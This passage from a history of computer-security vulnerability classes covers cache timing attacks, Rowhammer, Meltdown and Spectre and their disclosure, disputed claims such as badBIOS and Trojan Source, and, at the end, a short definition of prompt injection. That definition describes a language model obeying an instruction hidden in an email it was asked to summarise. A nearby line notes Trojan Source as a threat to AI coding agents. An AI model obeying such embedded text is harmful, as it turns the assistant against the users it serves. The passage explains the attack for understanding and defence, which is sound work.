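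Vendors chose different fixes. FreeBSD released patches that disabled hyper-threading, and Ubuntu turned it off by default. Red Hat patched OpenSSL instead, though Percival believed the patch blocked only the specific attack he had shown.

Nobody yet knew how well the attack would work on a busy server. The spy and its victim had to run on the same processor core at the same time. Andy Isaacson explained in the Linux thread that other programs would often interfere, but he left the question open. CERT Coordination Center's *Simultaneous multithreading processors may leak information through cache eviction analysis techniques* (2005) also called the attack's viability on busy systems unclear.

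Torvalds was more confident, writing that he would be "really surprised" if anyone managed a real attack on a real PGP key, and that the approach was neither new nor specific to hyper-threading. He was right that it was not specific to hyper-threading, but that made the problem worse, because turning off the feature would not remove it. Percival replied, in a comment quoted in Slashdot's *Hyper-Threading, Linus Torvalds vs. Colin Percival*, that "when Linus doesn't understand a problem, he won't fix it".

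The scepticism seems to have affected how Debian handled the flaw, *CVE-2005-0109*. In its record, Debian marked the issue "ignored" for three kernel versions, noted that on the Linux list "nearly everyone disagreed that this a practical attack", and suggested fixing OpenSSL instead.

Torvalds's prediction held for nine years, until *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) described an attack on GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP. The attack recovered on average 96.7 per cent of the bits of a secret key by observing a single signature or decryption. It used a cache shared by all of a processor's cores, so the spying program no longer had to run on the same core as its victim. It also worked between virtual machines, which cloud companies use to keep customers apart on the same hardware. CERT/CC filed the vulnerability under CWE-200, "Information Exposure", a category too broad to identify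 the cause.

### Rowhammer

Unlike cache attacks, which let one program learn about another, Rowhammer lets a program change another's data without writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and refreshes the charge many times a second because it leaks. As manufacturers packed cells more closely, repeatedly reading one row of cells began to disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits.

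In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. In 110 of them, including all those from 2012 and 2013, repeatedly accessing one row of memory flipped bits in nearby rows. In the worst case, this took about 139,000 accesses, few enough to fit between two refreshes. The industry already knew something about the problem, since Intel had applied for patents on remedies.

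Kim and colleagues studied the fault mainly as a reliability problem and proposed a low-overhead fix, in which the memory controller occasionally refreshes a row's neighbours at random. But they also saw that the fault broke the isolation between programs. They believed someone could develop it into an attack, perhaps one that took control of the machine, and left that work to others.

It was reasonable to ask how an attacker could use a flipped bit whose location was hard to choose, and earlier work had partly answered this. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel had heated a computer's memory with a lamp until a bit flipped, and used the error to escape the restrictions on a Java program. Their attacker had to be standing next to the machine, which most threat models exclude, whereas Rowhammer needed only software.

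In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, both at Google, published two working attacks. In one, an ordinary Linux program flipped a bit in the tables that tell the processor which memory each program may use. The program could then rewrite those tables to gain access to all the machine's memory. The other escaped from a sandbox that Google used to confine untrusted code. About half of the laptops Seaborn and Dullien tested showed bit flips.

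Seaborn and Dullien remarked that faults considered "only" reliability problems often turn out to affect security, as the C shell's formatting bug had. The attack came less than a year after the reliability study. Computer makers responded with firmware that refreshed memory more often, which used somewhat more power and reduced speed somewhat. By the end of 2016, other researchers had flipped bits from a script in a web browser and taken over Android phones.

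### Working as specified

The Pentium 4 in Percival's test worked as its manual specified. A processor's specification defines the result of each instruction, but it generally doesn't guarantee that the time taken will be independent of other people's secrets. The designers of AES had relied on a similarly simplified model of the machine. Gutmann (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, compared that model to "a basic Newtonian physics-level approximation of the world", good enough for most purposes.

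Memory is a less clear case, because a chip that loses data has arguably failed at its main job. But the DDR3 standard of the time set no limit on how often a program could open the same row between refreshes, so a program that caused the errors stayed within the standard. A newer standard for phone memory, published in August 2014, gave manufacturers a way to state such a limit.

People who reported these flaws therefore had to argue that the hardware had broken an unwritten rule. Software developers had relied on such rules for decades, for example that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Without a written rule, each group could also reasonably expect another to provide the fix. Intel expected a fix in software, Kleen expected one from the developers of encryption libraries, and those developers had written their code based on assumptions about the processor.

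Percival proposed that hyper-threading processors carry a flag indicating whether their caches had been designed to prevent timing leaks, so that the operating system could take its own precautions if they had not.

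## Speculative execution, 2017 to 2026

The cache attacks of 2005 revealed which data a program had used, so they worked mainly on encryption software, whose use of memory depended on the key. In January 2018, several groups of researchers announced that the same timing differences could expose almost anything in a computer's memory. They had found that a processor would act on secret data in instructions it later discarded.

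### What the processor leaves behind

A program often reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from main memory, and waiting could waste several hundred processor cycles. With speculative execution, the processor guesses the outcome based on earlier outcomes and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results and returns to the decision.

In the hotel example, guests keep sealed letters in the safe, and the porter has to check a guest's name before opening one. The check is slow, so he starts on the request before it finishes. A guest hands him a slip asking him to open the letter for room 12, then fetch the theatre listings from the cellar if it says yes or the train times if it says no. By the time the porter learns that this guest isn't from room 12, he has opened the letter and brought up the listings. He reseals the letter and refuses the request, but the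 listings are still on his desk. When the guest asks for them and gets them at once, he can tell that the letter said yes.

In this kind of attack, the processor reads a secret value from memory too early and uses it to choose which of two other items to fetch into the cache. When the processor detects the mistake, it discards the instructions it ran too early and erases their results, including the secret, but the fetched item stays in the cache. Timing access to both items shows which one is cached, which reveals one bit of the secret. Researchers call the discarded instructions "transient" and these attacks "transient-execution attacks".

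Processor designers had a good reason to think discarded instructions were harmless, because the processor correctly restored its registers and memory, whose contents its specification describes. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that wrong guesses had no "security implications". Intel's manuals had documented the behaviour. Jann Horn (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, quoted passages stating that a processor could load data before it had settled earlier decisions, and that data might enter the cache even though the program never accessed it in the normal way.

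Meltdown and Spectre, the two attacks announced in 2018, cross different boundaries. Meltdown crosses the boundary between an ordinary program and the kernel. The attacker's own program reads the kernel's memory, which on most systems included a map of the rest of the machine's memory. The processor marks the kernel's memory as forbidden to ordinary programs, but many Intel chips fetched the data slightly before enforcing that restriction.

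Spectre crosses the boundary between one program and another, or between a web page's script and the browser running it. The attacker trains the processor to expect one outcome so that it guesses wrongly while running the victim's code. That code is allowed to read the victim's secrets, and for a moment it handles them in a way its programmer ruled out. Kocher and colleagues compared part of their method to return-oriented programming because both reuse fragments of the victim's own code, but unlike return-oriented programming, Spectre needs no bug in the victim's program.

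### Fogh's negative result

Anders Fogh analysed malware for a German security company and studied processors in his spare time. Around the end of 2016 he began to suspect that speculative execution might expose the kernel. In March 2017 he took the idea to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz at Graz University of Technology. Fogh (2018) wrote in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* that all three were "super skeptical", and they finished another project instead. Gruss remembered telling Fogh the previous year that chipmakers would have found such an obvious hole in testing (Taipei Times, 2018). Both accounts are recollections from the week or so after the disclosure, but Fogh and Gruss had little reason to invent doubts that had proved wrong.

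One source from the time, *Negative Result* (Fogh, 28 July 2017), records the general belief. Fogh wrote that most researchers would immediately think an ordinary program could not read kernel memory, because the tables that control memory access block it. He explained why he found that answer too simple, listed four assumptions about how Intel's processors worked, and tested them on a laptop chip.

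Fogh's program asked for a value from the kernel and used it in a second request. The timings showed that the processor carried out the second request even though the first was forbidden. Fetching the data from the second request again took about 71 cycles, compared with 286 when he left that request out. But the kernel value always seemed to arrive as zero. Fogh concluded that Intel's processors probably blanked out forbidden data, and he reported that the attack had failed.

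Fogh was wrong about the blanking. Horn had seen the same zeros, but only for data that was not sufficiently cached, and Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Meltdown* that even their working attack sometimes returned a zero by mistake. Fogh's experiment was sound, but he ran it under conditions in which the effect did not appear. He later thought he had simplified it too far.

The post was still valuable because it also reported what had worked. Discarded instructions left traces that a program could measure, and the processor kept speculating after a program had broken the rule separating programs from the kernel. Fogh said these two findings felt like opening a Pandora's box. Because he had published his reasoning and his test, others could look for the mistake.

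### Four groups in eight months

Horn had already reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. His first report did not include Meltdown. He and his colleagues had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly, but "thought that it was unlikely". They later tested the idea, found that it worked and reported it before Fogh's post appeared.

Paul Kocher, who had published the timing attack on RSA in 1995, left a full-time job in 2017 and began studying how processor designers traded security for speed. He and his co-authors found Spectre independently of Project Zero, and learned of its overlapping work only after reporting their own.

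The other two groups found Meltdown late in the year. In November Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer who worked at the German company Cyberus, puzzled over Fogh's post with friends one evening in Dresden. He went home to try the idea and had it working by two in the morning. He told a reporter that his first reaction was "It can't be true".

The Graz group's clue was instead KAISER, a Linux patch that Gruss had posted on 4 May and described in Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*. It removed most of the kernel from the memory map that ordinary programs use, so that those programs could no longer work out where the kernel was. The patch addressed a modest problem, yet by autumn engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard on it without always explaining why. Gruss said that Amazon wanted every Linux user to have the patch, even though the company had found that one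 version made certain operations take about 400 per cent longer. The group inferred that the companies knew of something worse. On 3 December its members tried a Meltdown attack, and when it succeeded they at first assumed they had made a mistake.

These rediscoveries were strong evidence that the flaws existed, because each group had its own working code and two of them had expected the attack to fail. They were weaker evidence that the groups came up with the idea independently, since Prescher started from Fogh's post and the Graz group had heard the idea from Fogh. Even Horn and Kocher's group, who had less contact with the others, drew on the same published research.

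That shared research probably explains the timing. Fogh compared processor research to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same frontier. Percival and others had shown in 2005 what caches reveal. From 2013, researchers found that a processor carried out much of a forbidden read before blocking it, and in 2016 others found that its predictions leaked information too. By the end of that year, Fogh wrote, Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides". He wrote this account in hindsight and admitted that other people would pick other papers. But if four groups could make the discovery within about eight months, an attacker could have made it too, and would not have reported it to Intel.

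### Seven months of secrecy

Intel coordinated the response and kept it confidential. Google usually kept vulnerabilities secret for at most 90 days, but 216 days passed between Horn's report and publication. The delay was defensible because the fixes involved processor firmware and every major operating system, and the companies wanted to release them together.

Linux developers objected more to how Intel divided people up than to the secrecy itself. According to *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), Microsoft and Apple heard about the flaws in August 2017. The Linux companies Red Hat and SUSE heard in September but could not talk to each other. Thomas Gleixner and the other developers who maintained Linux for Intel-type processors got a partial account of Meltdown in October and learned of Spectre only on 21 December, thirteen days before it became public. Greg Kroah-Hartman,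 who maintains the stable versions of Linux, told an audience that "all of our Christmas vacations were ruined," eWeek reported. He also complained in August 2018 that Intel had left out Debian altogether, although most of the world ran either Debian or its own version of Linux.

The separation also led to bad patches. Gleixner counted three sets of Linux patches for Spectre, all of them broken, and described a discussion that made no progress because people lacked information. Open-source projects normally catch such mistakes by letting many people read a patch, but the embargo had prevented this.

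Kroah-Hartman said that Intel handled later flaws better. By 2019 the Linux developers had a formal procedure with encrypted mailing lists and a written pledge of confidentiality. The pledge replaced non-disclosure agreements, which the developers could not sign as a body because they were an informal community. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* names Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner as the officers who receive reports.

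### "Operating as designed"

The Register reported on 2 January 2018, about a week before the planned announcement, that Intel's chips had a serious flaw. Intel said the next day that the attacks gathered data from devices "operating as designed". It also said that reports were incorrect to describe the attacks as caused by a "bug" or a "flaw" and unique to Intel.

Parts of this were true. Spectre also worked on AMD and Arm processors, and Arm likewise said that speculation was working as intended. Lipp and colleagues agreed that there was no security problem under the abstract definition of what a processor should do; the problem was in the actual hardware.

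The statement was a misleading response to Meltdown, though. Lipp and colleagues could read kernel memory on every Intel processor they listed and on one Samsung phone chip, but not on AMD's processors or the other Arm designs they tried. Keeping ordinary programs out of kernel memory was an explicit rule, and enforcing it was part of the processor's purpose. A processor that lets a program break that rule has a vulnerability, whether or not it works as its engineers designed it.

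Torvalds had dismissed Percival's cache attack in 2005, but this time he blamed Intel. On the day of the announcement, he wrote to an Intel engineer that someone at the company should admit its processors had issues "instead of writing PR blurbs that say that everything works as designed". He also wanted a way to switch the workarounds off so that they would not slow down better processors.

CERT/CC initially wrote that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware," in a notice quoted by VentureBeat (2018). A day later it withdrew the recommendation and told people to install updates. An Intel spokeswoman said the change corrected inaccuracies, while CERT/CC said its understanding was developing quickly. The original sentence was a fair description of Spectre but useless as advice, because there were probably no unaffected processors of the same kind to buy.

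### How fast the attacks were, and what the fixes cost

The researchers published working attacks with measured speeds, which made the findings hard to dismiss.

| Attack | What it read | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, data in the fastest cache | kernel memory | up to 582 KB a second | Lipp and colleagues |
| Meltdown, data only in main memory | kernel memory | 3.2 KB a second, after improvements | Lipp and colleagues |
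| Spectre | a test program's memory | about 10 KB a second | Kocher and colleagues |
| Spectre, first variant | kernel memory | about 2,000 bytes a second | Horn |
| Spectre, second variant | the host's memory, from inside a virtual machine | about 1,500 bytes a second | Horn |

At 1,500 bytes a second, copying 64 gigabytes of memory would take nearly a year and a half. But a 2,048-bit number from an encryption key takes up only 256 bytes, so an attacker who knew where to look could copy it in under a fifth of a second.

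The Meltdown demonstrations were more convincing than the Spectre ones. They worked on Linux, Windows and Android, and on rented machines in Amazon's cloud, where the researchers avoided reading other customers' memory. The Spectre attacks depended on more specific conditions. Horn's attack using the first variant relied on a Linux feature that lets users submit small programs for the kernel to run, and he had not found suitable code already in the kernel. His attack from a virtual machine needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and it relied on one version of the host's software. Kocher and colleagues attacked programs they had written themselves, though they also showed that a script could read the memory of the browser running it.

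Linux developers already had KAISER, which happened to be a good defence against Meltdown. It removed most of the kernel from a program's memory map, leaving Meltdown little to read. This slowed programs whenever they called the operating system, so estimates of the slowdown varied with the workload. Intel said that average users would notice little, while chipmakers and other companies acknowledged performance losses of up to 30 per cent in unusual cases. The tests cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Disputes CPU Bug Claims* found little or no slowdown in most desktop programs.

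Spectre was harder to fix. Intel's first firmware updates made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel told people to stop installing them (University of Michigan, *Apply updates for computer chip vulnerabilities*, 2018). Linux adopted a software method called a retpoline, which replaces jumps whose destination the processor would otherwise have to guess. More than two years later, Corbet (2020) described kernel developers "going out of their way" to avoid such jumps because the replacement was so slow.

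### From one anomaly to a class

Kocher predicted in January 2018 that more variants would follow. Readers were so ready to believe this that a hoax website announcing two, Skyfall and Solace, briefly attracted attention that month. By May, Horn and a Microsoft researcher had reported a real one. Foreshadow, a relative of Meltdown, followed in August and broke Intel's SGX, a feature for protecting data even from a machine's own operating system. Kroah-Hartman (2018) called the flaws a "totally new class of vulnerabilities" in his October slides, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*.

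A list of variants does not show what they have in common or which are missing. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues sorted the attacks by why the processor discarded the instructions. Spectre attacks followed a wrong prediction by the processor, and the paper divided them by which predictor was wrong and how an attacker could cause the error. Meltdown attacks followed an instruction that broke a rule, which the processor detected too late, and the paper divided them by which rule was broken.

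The researchers tested the combinations that had no known attack and found six attacks that others had overlooked. Two were of the Meltdown kind, and four were new ways of misleading a predictor. One of the Meltdown attacks also affected AMD processors, which had resisted the original. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, reported seven attacks that November. Mann and Christey had compared early lists of vulnerabilities to chemistry before the periodic table. The researchers' table, like the periodic table, had gaps that showed where to look for new discoveries.

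Canella and colleagues' grouping predicted flaws that nobody had yet seen. This was better evidence for a class than the growing number of names, because people can always group flaws after they are found. The work also showed that most defences, including ones already in use, could not fully stop every variant. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) used a similar classification to suggest further attacks and judge how feasible they were.

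Researchers kept finding variants. In May 2019 three teams published attacks, including ZombieLoad and RIDL, that captured data passing through small buffers inside Intel processors. *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* (2019) described leaks on processors that resisted Meltdown. The US National Security Agency's *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors* (2019) referred to a "continued pace of discovery" and directed readers to websites that the agency could keep up to date.

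### Disputes about practicality

By 2020 the security community generally accepted that transient execution could leak data, but people still argued about whether particular variants were worth fixing.

Load Value Injection (LVI), which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues announced in March 2020, reverses Meltdown by planting data in the victim rather than extracting it. The victim's code briefly uses the planted value in place of its own and leaks its secrets. Intel replied that LVI had too many complex requirements to be practical where the operating system and the software managing virtual machines could be trusted. The researchers mostly agreed about ordinary programs. But their main target was SGX, which Intel sold as protection for cases where the operating system could not be trusted, so Intel's condition did not apply. Intel released new tools for SGX programmers. In the researchers' early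 tests, full software protection slowed SGX programs by a factor of 2 to 19.

The optimists also turned out to be wrong about retpolines, which replace risky jumps with function returns. Developers thought an attacker would find returns hard to misdirect. Kocher and colleagues had listed returns as a possible target in their first paper, and Horn had experimented with them without a clear result. Four and a half years after that paper, in July 2022, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published Retbleed, an attack that misdirected returns on several generations of Intel and AMD processors. They found that the fixes slowed performance by between 14 and 39 per cent.

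In October 2024, during a discussion of yet another protective change to Linux, Torvalds lost patience with buggy hardware and "completely theoretical attacks", Tom's Hardware reported. The L0pht had attributed almost the same phrase to Microsoft in the 1990s. Torvalds complained that developers were slowing down everyone's computers to stop attacks that nobody had seen in use. Retbleed is a reason not to dismiss a variant merely because its first version is awkward, but it doesn't settle how much speed people should give up before anyone has seen such attacks in use.

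### Writing down what a processor may leak

In their first paper, Kocher and colleagues had called for hardware and software developers to reach a shared understanding of what processors are allowed to leak, as a more lasting solution than patches. In 2021, Marco Guarnieri, Boris Köpf, Jan Reineke and Pepe Vila defined this understanding precisely and called it a hardware-software contract.

A contract lists what a processor may reveal while it runs a program. One contract might allow it to reveal which memory addresses the program uses in its correct run, but nothing about addresses it touches after a wrong guess. A more permissive contract would allow both. Suppose a program *p* can start with either of two sets of secret data, *s* and *t*. Write *C* for what the contract allows the processor to reveal and *H* for what an attacker can really observe on the hardware. The processor satisfies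 the contract if, for every program and every such pair,

*C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *t*) implies *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *t*).

If two secrets produce the same permitted leaks, an attacker should not be able to tell them apart by measuring anything else. The programmer must separately make sure that the permitted leaks reveal no secrets. Encryption software that uses the same addresses for every key is safe under the strict contract, but under the permissive one its author must also prevent leaks after the processor guesses wrong.

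This divides the responsibility that Intel, Linux developers and library authors had passed back and forth in 2005. Different programs need different guarantees. *SoK* (2021), a review of the theory behind software defences, for example, treats encryption separately from the isolation of untrusted code, such as a script in a browser. The main limitation is that chipmakers have to commit to a contract. They have published guidance and some narrower promises about timing, but generally no full contract for their fastest processors.

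A contract is useful even if the manufacturer hasn't agreed to it, because it provides a bug oracle, an automatic test for whether something went wrong. In 2022 Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues presented Revizor, a tool that runs random short programs on a real processor and reports any leak the chosen contract forbids. It rediscovered several known flaws without being given a description of them, whereas the early discoveries had depended on somebody's hunch about a particular mechanism. In July 2025 AMD disclosed a new group of flaws, called transient scheduler attacks, that researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich had found with a version of the tool.

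### The catalogue catches up

The original flaws had CVE numbers when they became public, but MITRE took much longer to describe their shared cause in CWE. In March 2018 it added an entry for processor optimizations that remove or change security-critical code, with Spectre and Meltdown as examples. The entry fits the first variant of Spectre fairly well, because in that variant the processor runs ahead of a safety check. But it doesn't cover the traces left in the cache, and it describes the problem from the point of view of a programmer whose check has failed.

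CWE then added an entry in October 2021 for information left behind after transient execution. It did not publish a family of four entries, CWE-1420 to CWE-1423, until February 2024. The first covers transient execution in general. The other three cover narrower cases, in which structures shared between programs expose data, the processor forwards data incorrectly, or one program influences the predictions made for another. An Intel engineer submitted the general entry, and people from AMD and Arm contributed to it.

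The CWE family arrived a little over six years after the disclosure, when researchers had already been using their own classification for more than five. The delay was partly because CWE did not cover hardware until 2020, and partly because the rivals had to agree on wording that described all their products. Anyone who waited for the catalogue before accepting the class would have missed almost all of its development, but the entries do give chip designers a list of causes to check before they build anything.

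### The latest variants

By the middle of the 2020s, many new attacks bypassed defences against older ones. Branch History Injection, published in 2022, partly defeated hardware protections that Intel and Arm had added against Spectre. The same year, researchers at MIT used speculation on Apple's M1 chip to test guesses at a pointer-authentication code without causing the program crash that would normally have exposed them. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) examined more broadly how speculative attacks weaken defences against memory corruption.

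In May 2025 the ETH Zurich group announced Branch Privilege Injection, which used a delay in updating Intel's branch predictors to bypass a Spectre defence in place since 2018. Intel issued new firmware, which the researchers found slowed one processor by up to 2.7 per cent. VMScape, announced in September, let a customer's virtual machine read secrets from the software managing it on AMD and some older Intel processors, at 32 bytes a second on one AMD chip. Linux developers responded by clearing the predictor's memory before an attack could exploit it, usually with little slowdown.

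Also in 2025, researchers at VU Amsterdam combined two flaws from 2018 to extract a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. The targeted virtual machine was their own, and Google paid them a $151,515 bounty. Cloud companies had defended against each flaw, but not adequately against the combination. The attack was a far stronger demonstration than the test programs of 2018 because it worked on a real system.

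Linux also gained a practical answer to Torvalds's objection that year, when AMD's David Kaplan added settings that let administrators choose which boundaries to defend, such as the one between users or the one between a virtual machine and its host. Administrators could now set the threat model, which people had argued about since Percival's attack. For example, someone who is the only user of a machine can turn off protections that a cloud company needs.

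Schneier predicted in 2018 that later flaws would let attackers change data as well as read it, and would be impossible to fix without buying new hardware. StackWarp, published in January 2026 by a group that included Michael Schwarz, fits the first prediction. It let the operator of an AMD server change what programs in a protected virtual machine did by interfering with the machine's stack. But it was a different kind of processor fault from Spectre, it required control of the host, and AMD could fix it with an update. Most transient-execution flaws have only leaked secrets, and manufacturers have dealt with new ones through firmware, software and changes to later chips.

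### A class without known victims

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft from real victims that used Meltdown, Spectre or a related vulnerability. The closest case came in March 2021, when the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre attacks among files uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. They seem to have come from a commercial tool for testing companies' security. They showed that somebody had made the technique usable, but not that a criminal had used it.

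This has at least three possible reasons, and the public evidence doesn't show which of them apply. Operating-system makers released defences against Meltdown, the easiest attack, within days of the announcement. Attackers also have simpler methods, and the US government's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, from CISA, described Spectre as more difficult to exploit. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since reading a cache leaves nothing in ordinary logs.

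Earlier classes of vulnerability had gained acceptance partly through visible attacks, such as the Internet worm. Speculative execution had no such event, but the people who had to pay for the fixes accepted it because several teams had working attacks, the manufacturers could repeat them on their own chips, and the explanation implied that billions of other processors behaved the same way. It would have made little sense for cloud companies to wait for a victim, since their business depends on keeping customers isolated from one another.

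## Failed claims and disputed classes, 2013 to 2026

Almost every claim described so far turned out to be right, because people rarely write histories of claims that were wrong. Drawing conclusions from these cases alone would be survivorship bias. Suppose 50 people each announce a new kind of attack, 45 of them are mistaken, and a sceptic rejects all 50 claims. A history of only the five true claims would show the sceptic wrong every time, although the sceptic was right about 45 of the 50.

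A few failed claims became well known enough to leave a record. They aren't typical, because each had something that kept people from ignoring it, such as a respected author or a famous predecessor.

### badBIOS

In October 2013 Dragos Ruiu, the Canadian researcher who founded the Pwn2Own hacking contest, described malicious software that he called badBIOS. The Register's *Indestructible, badass rootkit BadBIOS* (2013) reported his claims that it hid in the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer, and survived attempts to overwrite it. He said it infected Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and BSD machines and spread through USB sticks. He also claimed that infected computers with no network connection sent each other data by ultrasound, through their loudspeakers and microphones.

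Ruiu did offer an experiment. *badBIOS* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an account in which data kept flowing after Ruiu had removed a machine's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth cards and unplugged its power cord, but stopped when he removed the speaker and microphone. The test was sensible, but nobody else had seen it. Readers of Schneier's blog asked where Ruiu had observed the data, since a program that could display it should also have shown which device was carrying it. One suggested checking for the sound itself with an ultrasonic microphone and a second-hand oscilloscope, for less than $50.

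Until Ruiu released data, people had to argue from plausibility and reputation. Rob Graham of Errata Security examined each claim and concluded that "everything Dragos describes is plausible". McRee (2013), in *Happy Halloween*, reminded readers of the security institute SANS who Ruiu was and said his claims might be true. Schneier had first suspected a hoax, but wrote that "enough others are taking it seriously that I think it's a real story", though he didn't know whether the facts were real. Most of those others had no more evidence than he did, so their number gave little extra reason to believe the claims.

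Graham's method also had a weakness. If five unusual features were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being real, the chance that all five were real would be about 3 per cent.

Ruiu then handed over some forensic data. Arrigo Triulzi examined it and told Ars Technica he was "increasingly skeptical due to the lack of evidence", as *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims* (l33tdawg, 2013) reported on 7 November. Other researchers still could not reproduce the findings. The supposed signs of infection in the released files turned out to be normal data, and nobody has publicly confirmed a case of badBIOS since. An honest mistake would explain this at least as well as a hoax, because anyone who watches a computer closely for three years will see some odd behavior.

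Hanspach and Goetz (2014) built an ultrasonic link between computers and, in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, described how it could carry a user's keystrokes across several machines. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* pointed out that the link only moved data out of machines that were already infected. The research made the ultrasound part of Ruiu's story more believable but provided no evidence that badBIOS existed.

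### Skyfall and Solace

In January 2018, people took a hoax seriously for a few days although it came with no evidence. Meltdown and Spectre had been secret for months before their disclosure, and people expected more variants. On 12 January, nine days after the disclosure, somebody registered a web address for a supposed attack called Skyfall.

The site announced two attacks, Skyfall and Solace, but gave no technical details. TechPowerUp's *Skyfall and Solace Could be the First Attacks Based on Meltdown* (2018) reports the site's explanation that these were "still under embargo" until manufacturers had patches ready. A genuine researcher could have given the same explanation a month earlier. Both names came from James Bond films, as Spectre's could have, and also hinted at Intel's Skylake processors and Oracle's Solaris operating system.

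The AskWoody forum thread *Skyfall and Solace* shows how people checked the story. David Schor tried and failed to verify the attacks independently, and told everyone to treat them as a "completely unsubstantiated rumor" until better evidence appeared. He later added that operating system makers didn't seem to know anything about them. Forum members noticed that Graz University of Technology hosted the Meltdown site, while an unrelated company hosted the new one. The Register put the chance of a hoax at 99 per cent.

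The author soon admitted the hoax and called it a social experiment, according to BlackBerry's *This Week in Security* (2018). Errata Security, in a response reposted by Malware News, called the hoax "childish behavior seeking attention".

None of the checks was conclusive. In the autumn of 2017, most Linux developers would also have said they knew nothing about Spectre, because Intel had not told them. The better reason to disbelieve the site was that it gave people nothing to test.

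### The Supermicro chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards made by the American company Supermicro, and that some of the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. Specialists already knew that tampering with hardware was possible, but the claim that someone had done it to ordinary commercial servers on a large scale was surprising.

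Bloomberg's evidence was testimony from 17 sources and more than 100 interviews, according to ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories*. The companies named in the articles denied the story, and the three security experts Bloomberg had named expressed reservations about it. Critics wanted to see one of the altered boards, but Bloomberg never produced one. An outside firm tested a sample of boards and found none of the alleged chips, but this is weak evidence in Supermicro's favour because Supermicro hired the firm.

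Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but no independent laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that the chips existed. Outsiders can't tell how many of Bloomberg's 17 sources had seen a chip and how many had only heard about one, so the number of sources can't settle the matter. A single altered board would have been far more useful, because other laboratories could have examined it.

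### Trojan Source

Other claims came with working demonstrations, but people disagreed about what they had demonstrated. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge published Trojan Source in November 2021. It uses invisible characters that change the direction in which text is displayed. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes these characters because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Most compilers accepted them inside comments and quoted text. A programmer could therefore write code that a reviewer saw in one order and the compiler read in another, and the reviewer might approve a program that did something different from what the displayed code suggested.

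Boucher and Anderson told 19 suppliers about the problem in confidence and gave them 99 days from the first report to prepare. *Trojan Source* records that all 19 confirmed receiving the report and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Of the eleven that had programmes to pay for vulnerability reports, five paid, with an average payment of about $2,250. Two recipients publicly experimented with the technique before the secrecy period ended.

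Boucher and Anderson also observed that recipients tended to close a report immediately as no threat unless it resembled something "well-known and easily demonstrated, such as SQL injection". This is direct evidence that triage can screen out a finding because it is unfamiliar. But they didn't say how many suppliers had done this, and people whose reports have been turned down are not neutral witnesses.

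A CVE number would have helped, because recipients are more likely to read a report that has one. But the affected supplier normally assigns the number, so someone who can't get the supplier's attention can't get a number that way. Boucher and Anderson eventually went to MITRE, which issued two numbers against the Unicode standard itself.

Russ Cox, who led development of Google's Go programming language, rejected the paper's claims that the attack was new and an immediate threat. "None of this is true," he wrote, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *‘Trojan Source’ Makes Scary Headlines* (2021). He wanted people to focus instead on better review of code and of the outside packages that programs rely on. According to TechTarget, other critics said people had known for years how to hide code this way.

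The critics were at least partly right that the trick was not new. In May 2017 somebody had proposed banning such characters from quoted text in Go, Cox's own language, but it did not lead to a patch. Earlier knowledge of the trick had therefore not protected Go's users.

The evidence also supported Cox on the immediate threat. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, searched more than a billion code changes from 2021. It found 7,444 with suspicious uses of the characters, but 98.8 per cent of the results were false alarms. The rest included deliberately obscured code and test tools, but no clear attack on a real project. The search covered only public code, so it could not rule out attacks elsewhere.

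Suppliers also disagreed about who should fix the problem. Rust's developers made their compiler reject the characters, and GCC's developers added a warning. GitHub and the makers of several code editors made the characters visible. The Java team said the problem should be fixed in editors, not in the language. A later study of the disclosure, announced in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), argued that bounty programmes and the platforms for coordinating fixes among suppliers had conflicting incentives.

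By 2026, people were applying Trojan Source to a situation the original paper had not tested. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists it among the threats to AI coding agents, because a person approving an agent's command may see a different command from the one the computer will run.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a language model obeys text it was only supposed to read. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email might follow an instruction in that email. In the hotel example, somebody types the manager's orders and the guests' messages onto one sheet before the porter sees them. He can no longer check the handwriting, so he has to judge from the wording who is giving the orders.

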